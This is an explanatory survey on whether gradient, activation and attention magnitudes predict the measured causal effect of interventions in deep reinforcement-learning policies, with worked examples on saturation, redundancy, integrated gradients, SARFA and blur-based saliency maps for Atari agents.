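# Gradient and activation magnitude as proxies for causal influence in deep policies

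## What do gradient size, activation size and causal influence measure?

A deep policy is a neural network that chooses actions, for example in a game-playing agent or a robot controller. To find out why it chose an action, researchers often look for pixels with steep gradients, hidden units with high activations, or image patches with heavy attention weights. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all of these values, and people commonly read large ones as signs of what drives the action. A slower but more direct test is to change one pixel or unit, rerun the network and record how much the output changes. A magnitude proxy is the size of a gradient, activation or attention weight, used in place of that measured change.

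### From observation to action

At each step, an agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation. A full run, such as one game, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less: $G_t = \sum_k \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The policy maps observations to actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates deterministic policies, which map each situation to one action, from stochastic ones, which give every action a probability.

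For example, the Atari agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) take a grey video frame of 80 by 80 pixels as input. Four convolutional layers turn the frame into maps of visual features, and a recurrent layer of 256 units adds memory of earlier frames. The last layer outputs a logit for each available action and a value estimate, which is a forecast of the return. Logits are raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities: $\pi(a) = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. Every value computed between the frame and the logits is the activation of a hidden unit for that input.

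Other agents output Q-values instead of logits, which estimate the return from taking each action. In both cases, the greedy choice is the action with the highest score. The logit margin is that action's score minus the highest score among the other actions, and when the margin falls below zero, the greedy choice changes. Many recent robot policies, like language models, are transformers. Their layers alternate between attention heads, which move information between parts of the input, and small networks (MLPs), which process each part separately.

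### The proxies, one by one

The input gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output under study, $f$, such as the logit of the chosen action, changes as pixel $i$ changes by a tiny amount. A saliency map displays such scores over the image. For example, *STAR* (2026), a paper on robot policies, differentiates an action score with respect to the camera image and takes higher values on an object to mean that the action depends more on it.

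The same derivative exists for a hidden unit, $\partial f/\partial a_j$, and here too it describes a very small change to the activation.

The gradient with respect to weights is a different matter, because weights are the network's permanent settings and not its response to one input. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, scores each transformer component by

$$G_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\,\lVert \nabla_{W_i} \mathcal{L}_b \rVert_F ,$$

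the size of the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the component's weights $W_i$, averaged over $B$ batches and adjusted for the number of weights $N_i$. Ye notes that this measures sensitivity to changes in the parameters and not direct contribution to the output. It also starts from a loss, which needs a correct answer to compare with, whereas a policy in operation has only the action it chose. *Optimal Hydra* (2026), on training language models across many machines, ranks attention heads by a close relative, the sum of squared weight gradients.

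Multiplying gradient by activation gives $|a_j \cdot \partial f/\partial a_j|$. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived this quantity in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, with a loss as $f$, to estimate how much deleting a feature map would change that loss. The estimate would be exact if $f$ were linear in $a_j$, because setting $a_j$ to zero would then change $f$ by the slope times the distance moved. The paper also tries a unit's mean activation, on the reasoning that a feature detector that barely fires probably matters little.

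The last measure is the attention weight. An attention head compares a query vector $q$ with a key vector $k_i$ for each part of the input and computes $\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The weights sum to one and set the proportions in which the head mixes information from those parts. They do not determine how later layers use the mixture, and *GRAIL* (2026), a paper on training language models, calls them an unreliable indicator of causal effect.

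Gradient size and activation size can rank two units in opposite orders, even when the score is linear in their activations. For example, if the score is $f = 3a_A + 0.5a_B$, and $a_A = 0.1$ and $a_B = 4$ on the current input, then A has the larger gradient and B has the larger activation.

| Proxy | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 4 |
| Gradient with respect to the activation | 3 | 0.5 |
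| Gradient with respect to the unit's outgoing weight | 0.1 | 4 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.3 | 2 |

A's activation gradient is six times as large as B's, but B's weight gradient is forty times as large as A's. This is because the derivative of weight times activation with respect to the weight is the activation.

Researchers nevertheless use "gradient magnitude" for several of these. In Ye it means the weight gradient. The "Magnitude" baseline in *Beyond Patching* (2026) is a simple summary of gradients gathered over paraphrases of a prompt. Ye also cites two earlier works as using the gradient-magnitude heuristic, but neither uses Ye's formula. One, by Han and colleagues, discards weights that are themselves small. The other is *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), whose head score works out to gradient times activation. A finding that "gradient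 magnitude" succeeds or fails is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

### Influence as a difference between two runs

An intervention sets an input or internal value to something else and reruns the network with all else left as it was. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, put this formally: a hard intervention replaces the rule that computes a variable with a constant and leaves every other rule in place, so that later layers recompute from the new value. The causal influence of unit $j$ is then

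$$\Delta_j = F(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_j \leftarrow a_j')) - F(x),$$

where $F$ is the output one has decided to read and $a_j'$ the replacement value. As Geiger and colleagues point out, a neural network allows such manipulation with perfect precision, which brains and economies do not.

The formula concerns only the network. For example, blurring the ball in a video frame changes the network's input but does not move the ball in the game. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make a related distinction between a causal effect and an attribution, which is a score meant to measure how much an input or component contributed to an output. All the gradient scores above are attributions. An attribution is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and an explanation can look sensible to people without being faithful.

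$\Delta_j$ is undefined until $a_j'$ and $F$ are chosen. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines these choices for circuits, which are subnetworks that supposedly carry out a task. It lists six choices in the design of the intervention, in addition to the choice of output metric. It also compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same six choices.

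Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its mean over many inputs, or its value on another input. (In reinforcement learning papers, "ablation" can also mean dropping part of a training method and repeating the experiment.) Activation patching takes the replacement from a second, contrasting input, such as the same sentence with a different name. Zero is simple but arbitrary, and it can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use. Mean and patched values keep the network closer to its normal states, but they remove only the information that varies between inputs.

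In the two-unit network, zeroing A lowers the score by 0.3 and zeroing B lowers it by 2. If A is usually 0.6 and B is usually 3.9, setting A to its usual value instead raises the score by 1.5, and setting B to its usual value lowers it by 0.05, so A now has the larger effect. The ranking does not always change in real networks. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tried zero, mean and swapped values on the language model GPT-2 small, and the same component ranked first each time, though the size of the differences between methods depended on the replacement.

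For images, the usual replacement is a blur. Greydanus and colleagues blend a small patch of the frame with a blurred copy, because a grey square would add edges and colours. They blur only the current frame, so any information about the ball that the recurrent layer stored from earlier frames remains.

The measured size of a causal effect depends on which output is used. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a network that fills in number puzzles. Mean-ablating the neurons tied to one cell cut the correct digit's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The probability started at only about a half because the network was split between two valid placements, so it could fall little further than it did, whereas a logit has no lower limit.

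Greydanus and colleagues use the logits, which gave sharper maps, and score each patch by half the squared distance between the logits before and after blurring it. This score pools all actions, so a blur that adds the same amount to every logit can produce a high score without changing any action's probability. Someone who wants to know why the agent moved left would do better to track the margin between left and the other actions, or whether the greedy action changes. *Prism* (2026) tests whether the action changes in a board-game agent that sorts each position into one of a set of learned concepts. Overriding the concept changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 interventions.

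A change to the next action does not always change the return. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that turns right at a junction because of a road sign. Turning left would lead to the destination by a route of equal length, so the sign determines the action but has no influence on the distance travelled. Conversely, a slight change in behaviour can lose a game if it is repeated at every step.

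*Prism* measures the longer-term effect separately, by replacing the moves under one concept with random legal ones and recording the drop in win rate over 500 games. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) counts the steps that a policy with memory needs to settle. It typically needed about 250 steps from a cold start and about 50 from a memory state copied out of a solved episode. Randomizing a few key dimensions of the copied state brought the count back to 250, while randomizing all the others left it at 50, a difference that measuring a single action would not have shown.

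Michel and colleagues removed attention heads from a translation model one at a time. Of the 96 heads in one part of the model, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing half of those improved the translations. But when they removed heads together from the whole model, in order of proxy score, quality dropped sharply once about a fifth were gone. The effects of removing single units do not add up to the effect of removing the group, so a score for each unit does not determine their joint effect.

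### What each measurement costs

One backward pass gives the gradient of a chosen output with respect to every pixel and unit, whereas ablating them one at a time takes a forward pass for each. Scoring all 6,400 pixels of an Atari frame by blurring would take 6,400 passes. Greydanus and colleagues blur at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 passes per frame, or about half a million for 2,000 frames. The gap is wider in language models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

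Attribution patching exists to close that gap. It estimates the result of activation patching as

$$\hat\Delta_j = (a_j' - a_j)\cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j},$$

the distance the activation would move times the slope at its present value. Two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass give this for all components. With $a_j' = 0$ it reduces, apart from its sign, to gradient times activation, which is therefore an estimate of zero ablation and of no other intervention. The estimate is exact in the two-unit network above. In a deep one it leaves an error, $\Delta_j - \hat\Delta_j$, which Zhang and Wang (2026) analyse in *When Attribution Patching Lies* and which comes mainly from curvature in the layers downstream.

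This shortcut is not available for some outputs. The greedy action stays the same under small changes and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The return depends on the game or the physical world, but a backward pass through the policy stops at the policy's outputs. Measuring how a unit affects the return therefore generally requires running episodes.

### Rank correlation

Proxies and effects come in different units, so researchers usually compare the orders they produce. Spearman's rank correlation does this. Rank the $n$ components by proxy and again by measured effect, take the difference $d$ between each component's two ranks, and compute

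$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders −1, and unrelated orders about 0. Five invented attention heads show the arithmetic:

| Head | Proxy | Proxy rank | Effect of ablation | Effect rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.3 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |

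The squared rank differences sum to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Molchanov and colleagues used this measure to compare pruning scores that take little compute with the effects of actual removal, and Ye uses it to compare gradients with ablation.

If a head raises the score on some inputs and lowers it on others, its effects can cancel out in the average. Michel and colleagues therefore take absolute values before averaging and ranking the heads, a step they call crucial.

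The coefficient also ignores how large the effects are. Head B's effect is six times head A's, yet failing to rank B first lowers the coefficient no more than swapping D and E at the bottom, where the effects are small. The problem gets worse with more components. A proxy that orders nineteen of twenty components perfectly but ranks the most influential one last still scores 0.71.

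## Why can magnitude and causal influence come apart?

A gradient is the slope of an output at one point, whereas an intervention usually moves an input or unit some distance away from that point. Taylor's theorem relates the two. If an intervention changes an activation from $a$ to $a+d$, the output changes by

$$F(a+d)-F(a) = \nabla F\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top H d + R.$$

The left-hand side is the causal influence of the change. On the right, $\nabla F$ is the gradient at $a$, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, and $R$ is a remainder. A map of gradient sizes leaves out $d$ and the last two terms. Attribution patching and gradient times activation include $d$ but also omit the last two terms.

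Gradient times change is exact when the output responds linearly, because $H$ and $R$ are then zero. Gradient size alone gives the right ranking only if every input also changes by the same amount. For small changes, the first term is usually the largest, because halving $d$ halves it but cuts the curvature term to a quarter. The remainder shrinks faster still, and Zhang and Wang bound it by $L\lVert d\rVert^3/6$, where $L$ limits how fast the second derivatives change between $a$ and $a+d$. But the change made by ablation is often not small, since it can take a unit all the way to zero.

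*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the curvature term is large. An attention head computes both its query and its key from the same input $X$ and then multiplies them. With $X=3$, a query of $4X=12$ and a key of $5X=15$, the product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero therefore lowers the product by 180, but multiplying the gradient of 120 by the change of −3 predicts a drop of 360. The product is $20X^2$, so its second derivative is 40, and the curvature term is $\tfrac12\cdot 40\cdot (-3)^2 = 180$, which equals the difference between the predicted and actual drops.

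In a deep network, the shape of one unit's activation function does not determine the second-order term. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the unit itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their second-order correction therefore computes the term through all the later layers.

Small errors matter most when large effects nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues describe units that directly push the output one way but push it the opposite way through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so that patching the unit moves the output by 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total effect is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

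### Saturation

Consider a policy with two actions, left and right. Let $m$ be the score of left minus the score of right, so the agent goes left when $m$ is positive, and suppose that

$$m = 6\cdot\mathrm{clip}(x_1,0,1) + 0.5\,x_2 - 2.$$

The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. In the current observation, $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, so $m=4.5$ and the agent goes left.

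| Input | Gradient of $m$ | Predicted change when set to 0 | $m$ when set to 0 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | right |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | left |

Setting $x_1$ to zero reverses the action, while setting $x_2$ to zero barely moves the margin. Yet the gradient is zero for $x_1$ and nonzero for $x_2$. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the change still gives zero for $x_1$. Adding more terms of the expansion does not help either, because every derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero at $x_1=2$, so the whole change of 6 is in the remainder. Zhang and Wang's bound does not cover this case, since it assumes a smooth function and clip has a corner at 1. A smooth function that levels off, such as a sigmoid, causes nearly the same problem, because all its derivatives are tiny far along the flat part.

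Attention weights saturate in this way. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its match with the query, which is nearly flat when the weight is close to 1. Replacing the key can therefore move the head's attention elsewhere even though the gradient at the key is almost zero. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly for each replacement and using the gradient only for the layers after it.

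A corner in the function can also make the first-order estimate far too large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs $\max(0, x-10)$. At $x=10.1$ the output is 0.1, so setting $x$ to zero lowers it by 0.1. Gradient times input is 10.1, about a hundred times the actual change.

### Integrated gradients

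Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, responded to saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, called the baseline, to the actual input $x$. They multiply the average by the distance moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the policy above, with both baseline values at zero, $x_1$ goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 6 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so it averages 3, and $x_1$ scores $2\times 3=6$. The score of $x_2$ is 0.5. The two scores sum to 6.5, the difference between the margin on the actual input (4.5) and on the baseline (−2). The scores always sum to this difference, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

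In practice, a program adds up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness can be used to check whether there are enough points, since the scores in the example should total 6.5. With five points, only two fall on the slope, so $x_1$ scores 4.8 and the total is 5.3. With 25 points, $x_1$ scores 5.76.

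The result depends on the baseline. The score for $x_1$ is 3 if it starts at 0.5, but 0 if it starts at 1, because then the path never leaves the flat part. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and a near-zero network output, such as a black image for object recognition. A game agent may have no such neutral input, because it still picks an action on a black frame, and in the example the baseline makes the agent go right. A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, because $x_i-x_i'$ is zero there, even if a black object determines the move. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred image. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against, and in some cases averaging over several baselines.

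Even with a sensible baseline, integrated gradients do not measure the effect of removing one input. Suppose the output is $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and a baseline of zero. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1. Integrated gradients give $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the path from the baseline. A rule based on the Shapley value from game theory gives each input a score of one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues object to a rule in their own method that also gives all the credit to one input, because it hides that both are relevant.

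*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies these methods to agents that output Q-values and treats each method as an average of gradients over a chosen set of inputs. A saliency map uses only the current input, integrated gradients use points on the line from the baseline to the current input, and SmoothGrad uses random points around the current input. In the example, SmoothGrad would help only if the noise were large enough to take $x_1$ from 2 to below 1.

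### Scale

Suppose a robot's margin $m$ has a gradient of 20 with respect to a joint angle that varies by only 0.01 during operation, and a gradient of 0.5 with respect to a distance that varies by 10. The angle can change $m$ by about 0.2, and the distance can change it by about 5. The angle therefore has 40 times the distance's gradient but only one twenty-fifth of its effect on $m$.

Gradient size also depends on units. If an input in metres has a gradient of 20, the same input in millimetres has a gradient of 0.02, even if engineers rescale the first layer so that the robot behaves the same. Pixels in an image share a unit but vary by different amounts. A background pixel that stays black throughout a game may have a large gradient and still never affect a move.

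Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the dependence on units but, like gradient times activation, always compares the input with zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the effect with images of handwritten digits. Two networks give the same outputs for the same images, but one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other takes values from −1 to 0. The two networks have identical gradients, but gradient times input produces different maps. For example, a white pixel with a gradient of 3 scores $3\times 1=3$ in the first encoding and $3\times 0=0$ in the second. Integrated gradients also differ if the baseline is the number zero, which means black in one encoding and white in the other, but they agree if the baseline is a black image in both.

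### Redundancy

Suppose that $m=3x_1+3x_2-2$ and both inputs equal 1, so the margin is 4. Removing either input alone lowers the margin to 1 and leaves the action unchanged, but removing both lowers it to −2 and reverses the action. The gradient correctly predicts that each removal lowers the margin by 3. Someone who removes one input at a time and records only whether the action changes would still conclude that neither input matters.

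In a saturated policy the margin does not reveal the problem either. Let $m = 6\cdot\mathrm{clip}(x_1+x_2,0,1)-2$, again with both inputs at 1.

| Policy | Gradient on each input | $m$ now | One input removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1+3x_2-2$ | 3 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| $6\cdot\mathrm{clip}(x_1+x_2,0,1)-2$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | −2 |

Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this second kind to show that gradients and single removals can fail together. This complicates any test of a proxy, because gradients and one-at-a-time ablations agree perfectly on these inputs, yet both miss the pair's joint effect. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, however, give each input a score of 3.

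Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, draws on an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. Either rock would have broken it alone, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Similarly, a backup component contributes little while the main component works but takes over when the main component is removed, so a researcher has to ablate the main component first to find the backup.

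Testing every combination would find all such groups, but 20 units already have more than a million combinations. Mueller suggests also switching on components that are normally off. In both policies in the table, the agent goes right when both inputs are 0, and setting just one of them to 1 makes it go left. Mueller also points out that several causes in a neural network often add up, as in the first policy, in which case single ablations can still detect each one through the margin.

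Attention can produce the second kind of redundancy because its weights must sum to one. Edin and colleagues consider a head that gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the first position moves its weight to the second, which carries the same value, so the output stays at 1. They show that the gradient on the score $a_j$ of position $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j-g_k),$$

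where $z$ is the output, $s_k$ is the attention weight on position $k$, and $g_k$ is the effect on the output of a slight increase in that weight alone. In the example, $g$ is equal at the first two positions and the third has no weight, so the gradient is zero. Suppressing both positions would lower the output.

Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and report finding it in every language model they tested. They correct for it by flattening the attention weights during the backward pass. The third position then has some weight, so its difference from the others enters the sum and the gradient is no longer zero.

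### Constant activations

A hidden unit can have a large activation that does not vary with the input. Suppose a unit has an activation of 50 on every input and an outgoing weight of 0.1, so it always adds 5 to the margin $m$. Setting the activation to zero lowers $m$ by 5, but setting it to its mean leaves $m$ unchanged because the mean is also 50.

A second unit varies between 0 and 2, averages 1 and has an outgoing weight of 2. When it is at 2, zeroing it lowers $m$ by 4, and setting it to its mean lowers $m$ by 2. The constant unit ranks higher by activation, by gradient times activation and by zero ablation, while the varying unit ranks higher by gradient and by mean ablation.

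Each ranking is correct for a different question. The network depends on the unit's constant contribution of 5, and deleting it could change many actions. But the unit acts as a fixed bias, so it cannot explain why the agent went left on this frame and right on the next. An engineer who wants a smaller network could remove the unit and add 5 to the bias without changing the agent's behaviour.

Even the mean activation can be a state that the network never reaches. In Mueller's example, the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is at the circle's centre.

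### The choice of output

The examples so far have used the margin. Many studies instead differentiate the chosen action's raw score or its probability, which can give a different picture of the same policy. With two actions, the probability of left is $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the policy is undecided, 0.011 at $m=4.5$ and 0.00005 at $m=10$, so the gradient of the probability is tiny for every input when the policy is nearly certain. All inputs on a single frame share this factor, so it doesn't change their order. But it distorts averages over an episode, because an undecided frame counts 23 times as much as a frame with $m=4.5$ and the same margin gradients.

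With more actions, the order can change as well. If $z_a$ is the raw score of action $a$, then

$$\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial x_i} = p_a\sum_{b\neq a} p_b\left(\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation for Grad-CAM, a method that turns gradients at a late layer into a coarse heatmap of the image. The map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the maps for raw scores. Subtracting the maps removes regions that matter mainly to another class.

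*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests the logarithm of the probability as a third option. For two actions, its gradient is $(1-p)\,\partial m/\partial x_i$, which still shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. The logarithm helps with unlikely actions, but people usually want to explain the action the agent chose.

Raw scores avoid the shrinking, but their gradients can take any shape without affecting the output probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g$ but leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a classifier so that the raw-score heatmap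 for a picture of a soccer ball changes radically, while the output probabilities and the heatmap based on them stay the same.

Actual interventions have the same weakness if the experimenter measures only a single raw score. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend judging the effect of removing pixels by the change in probability or accuracy. They hypothesize that raw-score maps look sensible because a classifier's logits contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. The maps improved when they trained classifiers to bring this implicit model closer to the real data, and deteriorated when they made the match worse. If they are right, a sensible-looking map may reflect what the images look like more than what the classifier bases its decision on.

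The Q-values of a game agent's actions naturally shift together, because much of the return they estimate depends on how good the situation already is. Suppose $Q_{\text{left}}=2+10x$ and $Q_{\text{right}}=1+10x$. Each Q-value has a gradient of 10, but changing $x$ never changes the choice, since left is always ahead by 1. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced a network that computes the value of the situation and the advantage of each action separately, then combines them into Q-values. The paper shows separate saliency maps of the two outputs for the driving game Enduro, and the value map highlights the road.

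Published advice conflicts on whether to compute attributions from logits or from softmax probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* favours logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse. Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities and integration methods with logits, while the results of plain gradient methods fluctuated considerably between the two. For a greedy agent, the margin has an advantage over both outputs because it is unaffected by shifts common to all actions and does not shrink as the policy becomes certain.

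### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a score for agents with Q-values that accounts for shifts common to all actions' Q-values. The score compares the Q-values in the original state $s$ with those in the state $s'$ after an intervention, such as removing a chess piece or blurring part of a video frame.

In the main example, the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse, so methods that track a raw Q-value or the value of the position mark the queen as important. Removing the queen lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, so the loss does not explain why Stockfish chose the bishop move.

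SARFA first converts the Q-values into probabilities $P$ with a softmax and measures how much the chosen action $\hat a$ loses:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a).$$

A shift common to all Q-values cancels out. The method then applies a softmax to the other actions alone, which gives $P_{\text{rem}}$, and measures how much the intervention rearranges them:

$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}},\qquad D_{KL}=\sum_{a\neq\hat a}P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}.$$

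$K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and falls towards 0 as they change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

We can apply SARFA to the earlier saturated policy by treating its two action scores as Q-values. There is only one action besides left, so $K=1$. Removing $x_1$ lowers the probability of left from 0.989 to 0.182, which gives a SARFA score of 0.89. Removing $x_2$ gives a score of 0.014. SARFA ranks these inputs correctly because it changes them instead of relying on a slope.

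The second part of the score is open to debate. In the chess example, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without changing the chosen move's Q-value. Puri and colleagues count the pawn as irrelevant, but it may be the reason the agent rejected the other move, and removing it narrows the margin between the two. In an invented case, the chosen move has a Q-value of 3, two others have a Q-value of 1 each, and the removal raises one of the others to 3. The chosen move drops from a clear lead to a tie, $\Delta p$ is 0.32, $K$ is 0.75 and the score is 0.45. With the same $\Delta p$ and no rearrangement of the other moves, the score would be 0.48, so the penalty is small here.

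SARFA also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every Q-value by ten and leaves a greedy agent's choices unchanged, but it changes the scores by making the softmax much sharper. When the agent is nearly certain, $\Delta p$ can be small even if a removal greatly reduces the chosen action's Q-value advantage. With two actions, a fall in that advantage from 10 to 4 lowers the action's probability by only 0.018. The formula is not meaningful when a removal makes the chosen action more likely, because $\Delta p$ is then negative.

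Puri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Because the method works by removing pieces, it cannot show that an empty square mattered. Removing a piece may also create a position that could never occur in a game. The method changes only one feature at a time, so it can miss redundant features.

In a test of the maps, 40 chess players tried 15 puzzles. They solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA, 41% with the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with a method that tracks the chosen move's raw Q-value. On another 100 puzzles, three experts marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move. A marked piece scored higher on SARFA than an unmarked one about 92% of the time. These results show that SARFA's maps help people and match expert judgement, but not that they are faithful to the agent's own computation. Stockfish chose its moves by searching through possible continuations,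 and the experts marked what mattered in the position rather than in that search.

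## Do input gradients predict the effect of changing what a game-playing agent sees?

A direct test would use one output of the policy, such as its logit margin, and one kind of change to the screen, such as blurring a small patch. The gradient gives a predicted change in the margin for each patch, and rerunning the policy with that patch blurred gives the actual change. A rank correlation across patches then measures how well the two agree. The main experiments on game-playing agents tested slightly different things. Some researchers judged saliency maps by eye or checked them against people's accounts of how the agent plays. Others used the maps to guess the agent's next move, or to forecast which agents would fail when the game's appearance changed.

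### Blurring patches of the screen

Before 2018, researchers who wanted to visualise a deep game agent mostly used gradient maps. Greydanus and colleagues thought these maps were poor and replaced the gradient with a measured intervention. For a point $(i,j)$ on the current frame $I$, they compute a new frame

$$I' = I\odot(1-M_{ij}) + A\odot M_{ij}.$$

Here $A$ is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ sets how the original and blurred frames are mixed at each pixel. It peaks at the chosen point and falls off as a Gaussian with a variance of 25, so it drops to about 60% of its peak five pixels away and 14% ten pixels away. In Pong, blurring the area around the ball gives the network less precise information about the ball's position.

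Greydanus and colleagues describe their score as an approximation to a derivative in the direction of the blur. If the approximation is good, the gradient should predict the effect of each blur without any rerun. For a logit $z$, the prediction is

$$\Delta z \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_k}\,(A_k-I_k)\,M_{ij,k},$$

which is attribution patching with pixels in place of hidden units. The signs matter here, and a map of gradient sizes hides them. Suppose the ball is one white pixel in a row of three, with brightness 0, 1 and 0, and the blur turns the row into 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. If the gradients are 2, 2 and 2, the predicted change in the logit is 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.4 = −0.4. If they are −2, 2 and −2, it is −2. The two maps of gradient size are identical, but the predicted effects differ by a factor of five.

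Greydanus and colleagues put a gradient map and a blur map of the same agent side by side and judged the blur map easier to interpret. They did not compare this prediction with the measured effects. Their explanation is that a gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning, which make the frame unlike anything the game would draw. That may be why gradient maps look noisy, but multiplying a noisy map by the change in each pixel could still predict a blur's effect well.

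In their other main experiment, the researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move that a strong expert agent was most likely to make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents got the same training with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The blur maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games, and the first group's maps highlighted the hint.

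The blur maps also helped people judge the agents' strategies. Of 31 students who watched a pair of these agents play Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy. After they saw the maps, 58.1% did.

The experiment supports using blur maps to find a strong, localised cue. Greydanus and colleagues ran it only with blur maps, so it does not compare them with gradients. Saulières lists four later agent studies that also blur around a pixel.

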